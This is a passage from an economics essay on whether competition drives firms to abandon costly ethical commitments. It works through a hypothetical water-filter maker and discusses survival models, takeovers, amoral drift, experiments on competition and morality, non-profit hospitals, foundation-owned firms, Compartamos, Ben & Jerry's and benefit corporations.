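"Eventually" may be a very long time, though. By Dutta and Radner's formulas, a profit maximiser with the filter-maker's average earnings of £100,000 would keep up to about £840,000 in the business and, starting with that amount, would last about 120 years on average. A company that skips the tests and earns an average of £300,000, with the same variance, would keep up to about £590,000 and last about 1,500 years. If each year ten profit maximisers opened that lasted 120 years on average, along with one firm that had a 37 per cent chance of eventual ruin, there would come to be about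 1,200 maximisers at any one time. The firms that never fail would need about 1,900 years to outnumber them, which is longer than any industry stays the same.

Counting firms can also mislead. Dutta and Radner mention a model by Dutta and Sundaram in which most firms aim to survive, but the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth. If the same happened among filter companies, most companies might test their filters while most households still drank from untested ones.

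A rescue might not save the maximiser either. Investors might put in new money whenever its capital ran out. But it would keep running out, and if each rescue cost more than the last, investors would eventually prefer to sell off what was left.

### Harming rivals more than oneself

All these firms affect one another only through the market as a whole. A firm with market power, meaning one large enough for its output to move the price, can also damage a particular competitor. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, argues that profit maximisers may then lose to "spiteful" firms. A spiteful firm gives up some of its own profit to reduce its rivals' profits by more. This makes it less likely to survive than if it had maximised profit, but more likely to survive than its rivals.

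Suppose two companies supply all the water filters in a region. Each filter earns a margin of £12, less £1 for every 10,000 filters that the two companies sell between them. If both maximise profit, taking the other's output as given, each sells 40,000 filters at a margin of £4 and makes £160,000. Now one of them raises its output to 90,000 out of spite. The other's most profitable response is to cut its own output to 15,000. The margin falls to £1.50, so the spiteful company makes £135,000 and its rival makes £22,500. If each has to pay £50,000 a year in rent, only the spiteful company can stay open.

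Schaffer's argument concerns a firm that makes itself worse off overall, unlike a firm in an ordinary price war. If the company planned to raise its prices after the rival had closed, losing £25,000 a year could be a good investment, and a profit maximiser might do the same. The argument also requires a small number of competitors. In Luo's industry of tiny firms, one company could multiply its output many times over without noticeably affecting the others.

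### What kind of firm survives

A company can fail to maximise profit without being principled, for example by flooding the market to ruin its neighbour. Dutta and Radner's survivors may not be principled either, because the formula for their chance of ruin includes earnings, payouts and capital but not managers' reasons. Two companies with the same figures have the same chance of ruin, even if one manager hoards cash because he likes his job and the other hoards it so that the company can afford to test filters through a recession.

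In practice the figures would probably differ, because acting on principle costs money. With £500,000 in capital and no payouts, the company that tests every filter has an 8 per cent chance of eventual ruin. If it stopped testing, it would earn £300,000 in an average year, and the chance would fall to about 0.06 per cent. So even if competition leaves room for firms that do not maximise profit, it still favours those whose other aims cost little. Managerial caution costs less than testing every filter. Evidence on real firms is needed to show how often organisations with more expensive purposes last alongside profit-seeking rivals.

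Takeovers could reduce that room further. An outsider who bought the filter-maker could stop the tests, gain £200,000 a year and pay out the reserves. The company would survive with the same name and factory, but as a different kind of firm. Dutta and Radner leave takeovers out of their model, but suggest that including them might or might not change its results significantly. A bidder has to buy a large block of shares, may have to fight the managers for shareholders' votes, and could lose valuable knowledge when those managers leave. If these costs are high enough, no bid will be profitable. If they are moderate, the threat of a bid may stop managers from building up such large reserves. Starting with £1 million instead of £2 million would raise the filter-maker's chance of eventual ruin from 2 to 14 per cent, even if nobody ever made an offer.

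## How can a firm drop a principle its leaders still hold?

The fear of a takeover can make managers run down a company's reserves even if they think it unwise. Competition can likewise end the filter-maker's tests while every director still believes in them. The tests may end because the directors have fewer options than before, because different staff are carrying out their decisions, because shareholders have replaced the directors, or because the directors have changed their minds about what the principle requires. These causes need different remedies. More money would bring the tests back if the directors had run out of it, but not if new directors never wanted them.

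### Lost customers

When rivals cut their prices, the filter-maker must cut its own or lose customers. Suppose its owner needs £50,000 a year to live on. If the company earns £300,000 before testing, as in the earlier example, she can afford to test all 100,000 filters at £2 each. If competition lowers the price of a filter by £1, she can afford to test only three in four, and if it lowers the price by £2, only one in four, even if she cares about safe water as much as before.

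Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has spread, such as child labour. Children can be cheaper to employ than adults even after allowing for their lower productivity, so a firm that hires them can cut its prices. Its competitors must then hire children too or go out of business. In a less extreme market, they can refuse and survive on lower profits. Shleifer assumes that ethical conduct is a normal good, something people buy more of as their income rises. An owner who used to sacrifice profit to avoid hiring children will therefore sacrifice less when her profits fall.

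Shleifer rejects the hope that customers will eventually punish such firms, because most people want cheaper shoes and don't care who makes them. He is still optimistic in the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and richer people will pay more for ethical conduct, both as buyers and through government enforcement. He also thinks their moral views become less tribal. That may be true of whole countries over several decades, but it does little to help a company whose income is falling now.

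If lost income explains the change, testing should rise and fall with profits, and a windfall should restore it under the same owner. The Dish's *Competition And Corruption* (2012), a blog post about research on service stations that cheat on car emissions tests, reports that misconduct appears to increase with the threat of losing customers to rivals. This supports the link between competition for customers and conduct, but it doesn't show whether the owners disapproved of what they did.

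### Investors who want higher returns

Investors can have the same effect even if no customer leaves. Suppose the filter-maker needs a loan for a new factory, and the bank will lend only to a company that earns £200,000 a year. The directors can meet this condition by testing only half the filters. If they refuse to do so, shareholders who want the factory may appoint directors who will.

Shleifer describes competition for funds during the technology bubble. Companies that exaggerated their earnings could raise their share price, which made it cheaper to issue shares or buy other companies. Many young technology firms paid for daily operations by issuing shares, and Shleifer suggests that without creative accounting they might not have been able to raise capital cheaply enough to survive. Staff and suppliers with a stake in future profits can apply similar pressure, as *Amoral Drift in AI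 Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues about AI start-ups.

Loan terms and board minutes would help an investigator tell whether a lack of money or a change of directors ended the tests. If money was the constraint, the same directors should have cut the tests reluctantly and restored them once they had repaid the loan. If shareholders replaced the directors, the tests should have ended soon after the new directors arrived, and repaying the loan should not have brought the tests back.

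### Takeover and amoral drift

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, explain how a takeover can end the tests even if most shareholders want to keep them.

Suppose the filter-maker has a million shares, which are worth £1 each while it tests its filters and would be worth £3 if it stopped. The contaminated filters would do £4 million of harm to other people. In Hart and Zingales's model, each shareholder gives some weight, λ, to harm for which they feel responsible, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means counting it as much as their own money. In a vote, a shareholder supports testing if

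λ > (gain in value from stopping the tests) ÷ (harm) = £2 million ÷ £4 million = 0.5

If most shareholders have a λ of 0.8, the company keeps its tests. But suppose a bidder who cares only about money offers £1.50 for every share and announces that, if he gets more than half of them, he will force everyone else to sell at £1.20. Each shareholder is then better off selling, whether she expects the bid to fail or succeed. If it fails, she can buy back at £1, and if it succeeds, she has received £1.50 instead of £1.20. A small shareholder also barely feels responsible, because her decision almost certainly won't affect the outcome. The bidder gets a company worth £3 million for about half that.

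A board that wants to test may still stop before anyone bids, so that no bidder has anything to gain. Hart and Zingales call this pressure "amoral drift". It works in only one direction, because anyone who wanted to introduce tests at an untested company would have to pay £3 million for a company that would be worth £1 million once it started testing.

This asymmetry depends on the model's assumption that a shareholder takes harm into account when she has to choose, but gets no lasting satisfaction from having prevented it. She would therefore vote for tests but would not buy a company to introduce them. Hart and Zingales cite an experiment in which half the participants preferred to avoid deciding whether to share money. In another, between 10 and 25 per cent of households did not answer the door when they knew a fundraiser might be calling. This is reasonable evidence that people avoid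 moral choices, but a rich philanthropist who took lasting pleasure in safe water might still bid for the company.

The unrestricted takeover market in this example no longer exists in the United States. Delaware courts have made it difficult for a bidder to offer much less to shareholders who hold out, and common takeover defences in effect force the bidder to win a vote. Hart and Zingales therefore think the drift may be weaker than it was. In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), they report that shareholders now sometimes push companies towards actions that may reduce the companies' market value.

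One could detect this route by comparing similar companies with strong and weak takeover defences. If the threat of a bid matters, companies with weak defences should drop the tests first. An even clearer sign would be shareholders voting for testing and then selling to a bidder who had promised to end it.

### Promotion by measured results

The directors might also keep their jobs and beliefs while new managers take over below them. On the earlier figures, a quick tester ships 118 filters a shift and a careful one ships 57. Suppose five of the company's ten shift supervisors insist on careful tests and five tolerate quick ones. If the company promotes the two supervisors with the highest output each year, it promotes only those who tolerate quick tests. Within a few years they run the factory, although nobody has changed their mind.

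Shleifer gives a harsher example, in which senior officials in some countries auction government jobs that let the holder collect bribes. Honest candidates can't afford these jobs, so the jobs go to the people who will collect the most.

*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) cites a 2005 study of non-profit hospitals by Arnould and colleagues. The study found that when these hospitals faced more competition from for-profit ones, their managers' pay and job security depended more on financial results. Donors responded by giving less. This shows that competition can change what hospitals reward their managers for, but not that the trustees cared any less about patients.

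If promotion explains the change at the filter-maker, personnel records should show that each supervisor's average test time stayed about the same over the years, while the careful supervisors left or stopped being promoted. Promotion could not be the whole explanation if every supervisor's test time fell.

### Copying successful rivals

Managers often know that a rival is doing well without knowing why. If the filter-maker copies a successful rival's factory layout, the new production line may have no room for test benches. The directors would then have ended testing through a decision about floor space, without ever deciding against it. They would have changed their beliefs about how to run a factory while keeping their beliefs about safe water.

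Dewatripont and Tirole describe a more deliberate case in the American opioid crisis. Purdue Pharma played down the risk of addiction to its painkiller OxyContin and tied half of its sales representatives' pay to how much their doctors prescribed. Dewatripont and Tirole write that Purdue's strategy strongly influenced other companies in the industry. Some may have copied it because it worked, and others because they needed to keep their sales.

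Timing can help to distinguish imitation from an attempt to save money. A company that imitates should change after its rival becomes visibly successful, even if its own sales are healthy. It will probably also copy useless features, such as the rival's uniforms, which a company only trying to save money would ignore.

### Leaders who change their minds

According to Hart and Zingales, amoral drift may persist without a takeover threat because many directors believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value. Hart and Zingales think this belief is mistaken. A director who holds it could want safe water and vote for testing as a private citizen, but feel obliged to vote against it at work.

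Directors may also decide that refusing to compromise would achieve nothing because someone else would do the same thing anyway. Dewatripont and Tirole call this the replacement logic. Arms dealers use it to justify selling to dictators, and farmers use it to justify keeping animals in cages. The argument is sometimes correct. Suppose one filter in twenty is bad, as before, and the filter-maker can survive only by leaving half its filters untested. If it sold 100,000 filters, about 2,500 would be bad. If it closed and its customers switched to rivals that never test, they would get 5,000 bad ones.

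But the same argument also supports testing only a tenth of the filters if that is all the market allows. At each stage the directors can sincerely say that they are doing more for safe water than anyone who would replace them. Hart and Zingales raise a similar dilemma for the shareholders of a clean company with one dirty rival and leave it unresolved.

If the directors still want safe water, we would expect them to increase testing as soon as they can afford it and to welcome a law that forced every company to test. Directors who had only found an excuse to test less would oppose the law, because they would lose the money that saves.

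### The case that competition is irrelevant

So far it may seem obvious that fiercer competition makes ethical conduct harder. Dewatripont and Tirole prove that under certain conditions it makes no difference. In their model, a supplier chooses a price and a level of care, a, for each unit it sells. Its best choice of care satisfies

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

Here W′ is the benefit to society of taking slightly more care, and α is the weight the supplier gives to that benefit. The extra care costs c′ per unit. It also reduces what buyers will pay by φ′, which is negative if they like the extra care. No term in the equation depends on how many customers the supplier has or how easily they could leave.

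Competition makes a firm lose more customers when it raises its price, but it also makes each lost customer less valuable, and these two effects cancel out. Suppose better testing would add 10p to the price of a filter. If the filter-maker faces little competition and makes £3 on each filter, it might lose one customer in thirty. If it faces fierce competition and makes £1, it might lose one in ten. Either way, it loses 10p of profit per original customer.

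The proof has three main conditions: suppliers must care about the consequences of their conduct in proportion to how much they sell, prices must be free to adjust, and the cost of extra care must be proportional to output. Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that governments should not weaken competition policy in the hope of making firms more ethical.

The disagreement with Shleifer is largely about how an owner's income affects her conscience. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, she values a tested filter at the same sum of money however much she earns, whereas Shleifer assumes she will pay less for it as she gets poorer. Hart and Zingales describe a case in which competition favours the principle. If the price falls by £2, the filter-maker would make a loss if it tested every filter, but it could still earn £100,000 a year by testing none. Keeping the principle now means closing, which costs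 the shareholders £100,000 a year rather than the £200,000 they gave up before. They may be more willing to vote for the principle as a result, though Hart and Zingales admit that managers and workers may care a great deal about staying open.

Dewatripont and Tirole also explain where their result fails. If a regulator fixes prices and buyers prefer lax suppliers, more competition lowers standards, because a supplier still earns the full margin on each customer it wins by being lax. The result can also fail when a principled supplier can barely break even. If buyers favour less ethical suppliers, perhaps because they are badly informed, intense competition then pushes every supplier towards the standards of the least ethical one. In *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, Ponthière and Stevens (2024) show that something similar can happen even when buyers are ethical. As competition increases,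 a firm struggling to break even acts less and less on its own moral concerns, until only the buyers' concerns matter.

The filter-maker is close to that situation, since its rivals don't pay for tests and its buyers can't see them. Dewatripont and Tirole's theorem implies that its principle would be safe while its margins were comfortable, but not once the price had fallen by more than £1.

### Mice, markets and 45 experiments

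These theories assume that competition doesn't change people's values, only how much they lose by acting on them. In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech reported an experiment that seemed to show markets affecting values more directly. Participants could take money and let a mouse die, or give up the money to save it. Some decided alone, while others traded in a market where a completed trade meant a mouse would die. Those who decided alone were more willing to give up money to save the mouse.

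Falk and Szech suggested three reasons, which Ponthière and Stevens summarise: traders share the guilt, they see others trading and conclude that it is acceptable, and bargaining draws their attention to money. Breyer and Weimann disputed the experiment's assumptions and conclusions in 2015, and Falk and Szech replied. A market changes several things at once, so it is hard to tell whether competition itself was responsible.

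A later experiment by Falk and colleagues (2020) had no market. In one version, a single person chose between €10 and a mouse's life. In another, eight people each made that choice, and the mouse survived only if all eight gave up the money. Many more people kept the €10 in the group version. This suggests that feeling unable to affect the outcome may be enough to change behaviour, much as it is for the shareholders in Hart and Zingales's takeover. By contrast, Dewatripont and Tirole cite an experiment by Bartling and colleagues (2015), in which sellers chose both a price and either a clean or a polluting technology. More competition did not reduce their concern for the people pollution would harm.

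In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested how much such results depend on experimental design. They invited research teams to design online experiments that compared a competitive condition with a control. They randomly selected 50 of the 95 submitted designs, and 45 teams delivered working software. They then randomly assigned 18,123 participants to these 45 designs, about 400 to each.

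The designs varied widely. In one, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10p for each correct answer they claimed. Those in the competitive condition also got 70p if they claimed more than a randomly chosen opponent. The researchers measured how much people exaggerated. In another, the best of 25 people at a dull task won £10, and afterwards everyone decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

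On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The effect was −0.086 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027), and researchers usually call even 0.2 a small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person from the competitive condition would behave better than one from the control about 48 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition made no difference. When Huber and colleagues adjusted for four designs in which the two groups had dropped out at different rates, the average effect shrank to −0.066.

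The variation between designs was larger than the average effect. Seven designs showed at least suggestive evidence that competition made behaviour worse, two that it made behaviour better, and 36 showed neither. The true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 0.169 across designs. If they follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. We can therefore conclude little about competition in general from a single experiment, including the one with the mice.

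Huber and colleagues found no strong evidence that the effect of competition depended on whether bad behaviour helped people to win, but they had limited power to detect such a difference. The participants were strangers who competed online for small sums. They did not face bankruptcy, a takeover or ten years of seeing careless colleagues promoted. The small average effect is evidence against the idea that competition quickly corrupts people, but competition could still have a large effect on firms through money, ownership and promotion.

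### When a principle costs nothing or pays

A principle can survive much more easily if buyers can see that the firm follows it. Suppose they would pay £2.40 extra for a filter they knew had passed a test. A credible seal on the box would then turn the £2 cost of testing into a 40p gain, and even a director who cared only about profit would test the filters.

Without such a seal, buyers may know only the general standard of the industry. Baland and Ferroni (2026) show in *Do market forces erode moral actions?* that Dewatripont and Tirole's result then fails. If there are ten equal companies and one starts testing all its filters, the industry's average standard rises by only a tenth as much as that company's own. Buyers will pay about 24p more, whichever of the ten companies they buy from, whereas a monopolist would get the full £2.40. More competition therefore weakens the reward from ethical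 buyers, although it doesn't affect the company's own concern for safe water. Labels can help, but not everyone pays for what they say they value. Ponthière and Stevens cite a study of farm animal welfare in which some participants expressed moral concern but would not pay more for better welfare.

Loyal customers can help a company afford to keep a principle without necessarily making it profitable. Shleifer thinks protesters can persuade Nike not to use child labour because its famous name earns it extra profit, which it can spend on better conduct. If half the filter-maker's customers stayed after a £2 price rise, the company could test all 50,000 of their filters and earn £150,000, compared with £100,000 now. But customers who are loyal only to the brand would pay the same for untested filters, so the company would still save £100,000 by skipping the tests.

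Staff who share a principle can reduce the cost of keeping it. If testers care about safe water and will do careful work for 50p less per filter, each test costs £1.50. Unlike buyers, they also know whether the company really tests. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, intense competition can remove the influence of a supplier's own ethics, but the ethics of its workers, investors and customers still matter because their willingness to accept less money or pay more affects what the supplier earns.

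A rule that binds every company removes this disadvantage. If the law makes all filter companies test, they all pay about £2 more per filter, and the filter-maker no longer loses customers by being careful. Shleifer warns that such rules often fail where the state cannot enforce them, since each company can still save money by cheating. Competition can also weaken enforcement. If filter companies could choose which private laboratory certified their products, a strict laboratory would lose business to lenient ones, just as service stations in the research The Dish reported risked losing drivers to their rivals.

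## Do organisations with other purposes survive among profit-seeking rivals?

How long the filter-maker can keep paying for its tests depends partly on how quickly real markets drive out high-cost firms. In Luo's model of tiny competing firms, only those with the best technology remain in the end, but real industries look very different.

### Good and bad factories in the same industry

*What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reviews research on how much output businesses get from their labour, capital and materials. Within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes, on average, 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th with the same measured inputs. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found average ratios above five in China and India.

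Newer American figures show no sign that competition is closing these gaps. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024) compares plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles of productivity. In the average industry, the better plant produced about 59 per cent more from the same inputs in 1987 and about 70 per cent more in 2021. When larger plants are given more weight, the increase is smaller, from 58 to 63 per cent. The gap also varies widely between industries. In 2021 it was about 80 per cent among drinks manufacturers and 31 per cent among makers of vehicle bodies and trailers.

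Suppose an untested filter costs £9 to make and a test adds £2. The filter-maker then needs about 22 per cent more inputs per filter than an equally efficient rival that skips the tests. That difference is much smaller than the usual gap between a good plant and a mediocre one, so a well-run company could test every filter and still have lower costs than many of its competitors. A badly run company would have no efficiency advantage to offset the cost of testing. Syverson reports that more productive businesses are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry that economists have studied.

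The productivity gaps between plants probably overstate how much room companies have to pursue costly aims. Most studies measure output by revenue, so a plant that charges high prices looks productive even if it wastes materials, and some plants at the bottom may be about to close. A plant also typically keeps only 60 to 80 per cent of its productivity advantage or disadvantage from one year to the next. Unlike a bad year, from which a company can recover, testing is a cost it must pay every year.

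The US Clean Air Act Amendments imposed stricter controls on polluting plants in counties that exceeded the legal limits, which gave these plants a cost that some of their rivals avoided. Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, describes a study in which he, Michael Greenstone and John List compared these plants with others in the same industries elsewhere. The controls reduced the surviving plants' productivity by an average of 4.8 per cent. Many plants therefore survived despite the extra cost, but the figure excludes those that closed.

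### Profitable firms and efficient firms

Competition acts on profit, which depends on customers as well as costs. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated these influences by studying industries where they could observe both quantities and prices, including cardboard boxes, white bread and sugar. A bakery that makes loaves cheaply tends to sell them cheaply, so its revenue understates its efficiency. A bakery that needs more flour and labour per loaf may still survive because local shops prefer to buy from it.

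According to Syverson's summary, even for these nearly identical products, a shift in demand for a producer's goods affected its chance of survival four times as much as an equal shift in its physical productivity. New plants were slightly more efficient than established ones but sold far less, and they caught up mainly by investing in finding customers.

An organisation's purpose may attract customers or only add costs. A bakery known for hiring former prisoners may gain more from its reputation than it loses in training costs, whereas the filter-maker's hidden tests add costs without attracting customers.

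How easily customers can switch matters too. Syverson found smaller productivity gaps in American industries whose products were easier to substitute. Wet concrete is expensive to transport, so a concrete plant competes mainly with its neighbours, and he found that the least productive plants tended to be missing where plants were close together. The filter-maker's customers can switch easily, so it probably has less room than the average manufacturer.

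### Trusting a seller who cannot keep the profit

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that non-profits exist largely because of this kind of hidden quality. Someone who pays a charity to deliver food abroad will never see whether it arrives. A firm with owners could deliver less and keep the difference. The non-distribution constraint weakens a non-profit's temptation to do the same. Hansmann called the problem contract failure, because buyers cannot write and enforce a contract for a quality they cannot check.

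If he is right, customers' trust can offset non-profits' higher costs, even if their managers are no kinder than anyone else. A non-profit filter-maker might charge £2 more because buyers trusted it to test its filters. But buyers would have to know it was a non-profit and believe that somebody enforced the constraint. Non-profits may also survive because governments exempt them from tax, whether or not customers trust them more.

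### Hospitals in the same market

American hospitals offer the best comparison, because non-profit and for-profit hospitals treat similar patients in the same places. The non-profits have survived. Horwitz (2025) told Congress in *Testimony of Jill R. Horwitz* that they account for almost 70 per cent of admissions to community hospitals, while for-profit hospitals account for 17 per cent.

Non-profit hospitals have survived among for-profit rivals despite lower margins. Patel and Cadman (2026), in *The governance costs of hospitals without owners*, matched the two kinds of hospital by size, patients and other characteristics, using data from 2012 to 2017. The non-profits' operating margins were about 5 percentage points lower, but they held roughly six times as much cash. That cash might make up for the lower margins, since in Dutta and Radner's model a firm that keeps money in reserve can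 outlast one that earns more and pays it out. When 89 hospitals in the sample gave up their tax-exempt status, their cash fell by about $20 million each in the first year, roughly 60 per cent of what a typical one had held. Patel and Cadman could not trace where the money went, and some of it may have repaid debts. The non-profits also benefited from a tax exemption, worth about $37 billion in 2021, which the model leaves out.

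It is harder to say whether their purpose has survived. *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) examines a change in public funding meant to improve medical care for the poor. Duggan concluded that private non-profit hospitals responded to the financial incentives just as strongly as for-profit ones and were "no more altruistic". Government hospitals behaved differently, which he attributed to their soft budget constraint, meaning that a government backs their finances. The extra public spending did not improve poor patients' health.

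A hospital that responds to money may still have a mission, because a hospital that wants to treat the poor also needs revenue. The services it chooses to offer are better evidence of whether it has one. Horwitz reports that non-profits were 6.2 percentage points more likely than comparable for-profits to offer unprofitable services, such as emergency psychiatric care, and 4.2 points less likely to offer profitable ones. These results are consistent with Duggan's, because two hospitals could respond in the same way to a new payment even if only one of them runs a psychiatric ward at a loss.

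Whether non-profit or for-profit hospitals provide more charity care (free or discounted treatment for people who cannot pay) depends heavily on which hospitals are compared. Patel and Cadman found that non-profits provided about 36 per cent more than similar for-profits. But Becker's Hospital Review's *Despite tax breaks, nonprofit hospitals not matching charity care of for-profit counterparts* reports a study of 2018 data in which non-profits gave $2.30 of charity care for every $100 they spent, and for-profits gave $3.80. That study compared all hospitals of each type, so its figures partly reflect where the hospitals are and how many uninsured people live nearby. The comparison of similar hospitals is better evidence about the effect of ownership. Charity care is a small part of the budget for both types.

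Horwitz also reports that non-profit hospitals are less likely to offer unprofitable services, and more likely to offer profitable ones, where for-profits have a larger share of the local market. This suggests that a non-profit's purpose can weaken even when the organisation survives. However, for-profit hospitals may choose to open in areas where unprofitable services were already scarce.

Some of what competition removes may be waste. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan's study of elderly heart-attack patients, summarised in NBER's *Hospital Ownership Affects Heart Attack Care*, found that areas with for-profit hospitals spent about 2.4 per cent less per patient, with virtually the same health outcomes. They thought competition had probably made nearby non-profits more efficient. A manager looking for savings could improve the accounts either by cutting an unnecessary procedure or by closing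 the psychiatric ward.

Non-profits are at less risk of takeover than for-profits. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025), in *Control Without Ownership*, found that a non-profit hospital with poor financial results was half as likely to be acquired as a similar for-profit. This protects a hospital that loses money treating poor patients, but it equally protects one that loses money through bad management. Non-financial performance was unrelated to acquisitions, so takeovers do not remove managers for neglecting the mission.

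State governments can do part of that job. Patel and Cadman scored each state from 0 to 4 by how many of four kinds of rule it had, such as requirements on who sits on a hospital's board and powers for the attorney general to review sales. Non-profits in states with higher scores had better margins and gave more charity care. This is only a correlation, but it is evidence against the idea that a hospital must always choose between financial discipline and its mission.

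### Companies owned by foundations

A foundation, which has no owner itself, can also own an ordinary business. Separate foundations control the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Each foundation holds less than a third of the shares but about three-quarters of the votes, so no bidder can take over the company without the foundation's consent.

Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) that listed Danish companies controlled by foundations performed no worse than other listed companies. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and colleagues reported that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer than companies with other owners.

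It is hard to tell how much of this the foundations caused. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after the company has succeeded. If 500 of 1,000 new companies fail within twenty years, and the founders of ten survivors then set up foundations, all ten foundation-owned companies have lasted twenty years, compared with half of the original group, even though the foundations have not yet done anything. A fair comparison has to start when the foundation takes control and use other companies that are equally old and healthy at that point. Even then, founders may know things about their companies' prospects that researchers can't measure.

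The arrangement has one clear advantage over the filter-maker's. Carlsberg's foundation supports science with part of the dividends it receives, so its charitable aim doesn't make the beer more expensive to brew, and the company can compete like any other brewer. The filter-maker, by contrast, has to pay for its purpose before it knows whether it will make a profit.

A foundation can still put pressure on managers. In October 2025, while Novo Nordisk was losing ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, its chair and other independent directors announced they would leave after a dispute with the foundation over how much to change the board. Hansmann and Thomsen found in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) that companies did better when the foundation's board was more separate from their own. Patient ownership seems to work best when the owner is independent enough to judge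 the managers.

### From charity to bank

The Mexican lender Compartamos started in 1990 as a non-profit that made small loans, mostly to poor women. Relying on donations limited how many people it could reach, so in 2000 it moved its lending into a for-profit company that could raise money from investors. By the end of 2006 it had grown from about 60,000 borrowers to more than 600,000. The following year, its shareholders sold about 30 per cent of the company on the stock market for more than $400 million.

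Compartamos was charging borrowers more than 80 per cent interest a year before tax. Small loans are expensive to administer, but much of the interest was profit. Richard Rosenberg examined the sale in *CGAP Reflections on the Compartamos Initial Public Offering* (2007), written for a group that promotes financial services for poor people. He questioned whether the company had given enough weight to its borrowers' interests when these conflicted with its investors'. Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, compared Compartamos to the moneylenders that microfinance had set out to replace.

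Compartamos had few strong rivals and could have charged less, so lost customers do not explain its high rates. The pressure to charge more came from its need for capital and from owners who stood to gain from a high valuation. Non-profits and a public development institution held about two-thirds of the shares before the sale, so a purpose written into the owners' charters did not prevent it.

The company's defenders replied that high profits paid for rapid growth and would attract competitors, who would eventually bring rates down. Compartamos was very successful if its purpose was to lend to as many poor people as possible, but less clearly so if its purpose was to make them better off. Manuela Angelucci, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2015) randomly selected areas in northern Mexico where Compartamos would promote its loans. They found some modest benefits and little sign of harm, but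 nothing that transformed borrowers' lives. An organisation can keep an aim as general as "helping the poor" despite a large change in who benefits, because the aim doesn't include how much of the gain borrowers should keep.

### Ben and Jerry's under two owners

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's tried to protect its purpose by contract. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it for $326 million in 2000, the sale agreement created a separate board with primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever could appoint only a minority of the board's members, but it controlled finance and operations.

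For years the division caused little public conflict, perhaps because campaigning helped to sell ice cream. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states responded by selling their investments in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee who kept selling there. Ben & Jerry's board sued, failed to get an immediate order blocking the sale, and settled later that year.

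It sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza, and later alleged that Unilever had removed the brand's chief executive over its activism. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in September 2025, saying the company had lost its independence. In December Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as a listed company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which took over the brand and the dispute. Magnum soon announced term limits for directors that would remove the board's chair and two other long-serving members. Magnum described this as better governance, while critics saw an attempt to silence the board.

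The contract gave someone the right to go to court over the mission, a protection few corporate missions have. But the board could not run the business, and a manager can block a post in an afternoon, while a lawsuit takes months. The agreement also left room for dispute over whether a decision concerned the mission or operations, and the decision to stop selling in a territory concerned both.

### What a benefit corporation has to do

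In *The Truth About Ben and Jerry's* (2012), Antony Page and Robert Katz argue that the law did not force the company's founders to accept Unilever's offer, because the company had strong takeover defences and could have tried to use them. The common belief that the law did force them nevertheless helped to popularise the benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Delaware version.

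Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the benefit named in its charter. At least every two years, the company must report to shareholders on its progress. The law doesn't set how much profit the directors must give up, and it requires neither an outside audit nor a published report. Many other states require a public report that uses an independent standard. "B Corp" certification is separate and comes from B Lab, a private organisation.

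In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, not the people who are supposed to benefit. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Courts will generally accept a decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless nobody of sound judgement would have approved it.

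If the filter-maker adopted this form and named safe water in its charter, its directors could pay for tests without fearing that the law obliged them to maximise profit. That would remove one of the causes of amoral drift that Hart and Zingales describe. But if the board discussed the matter carefully and then halved the tests, it would probably win in court. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can also remove the public benefit from the charter, so a buyer who wanted to end testing would have to win control and hold a vote. A charter that required the company to test every filter would give shareholders something more specific to enforce than a promise to "promote safe water", which leaves nearly everything to the directors.

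### What the survivors have in common

The organisations that kept a costly aim all had a source of money that cheaper rivals could not easily take away. Non-profit hospitals have tax exemptions and large reserves, and many have few competitors nearby. Ben & Jerry's has customers who like the brand and, often, its politics. Carlsberg's foundation spends dividends from a large brewer.

An organisation with market power has more money to spend on its purpose, but it may not spend it that way. Capps, Carlton and David (2017), in *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits*, examined the argument that regulators should be more lenient about mergers between non-profit hospitals because a hospital with less competition can afford more care for the needy. They found no evidence in Californian data that non-profits used greater market power in this way more than for-profits did. Compartamos also had market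 power, and it kept its interest rates high.

Patient owners help when they can block a takeover and have some reason to keep the purpose. Foundations can block a takeover almost by definition, but whether they have a reason to keep the purpose depends on their charters and trustees. Buyers who value the purpose protect it more reliably, because an owner who drops it loses sales, but they can protect only what they can see and will keep paying for. Regulation that applies to all rivals works even when owners are indifferent and buyers uninformed, as it did for plants under the Clean Air Act, provided that somebody checks compliance.

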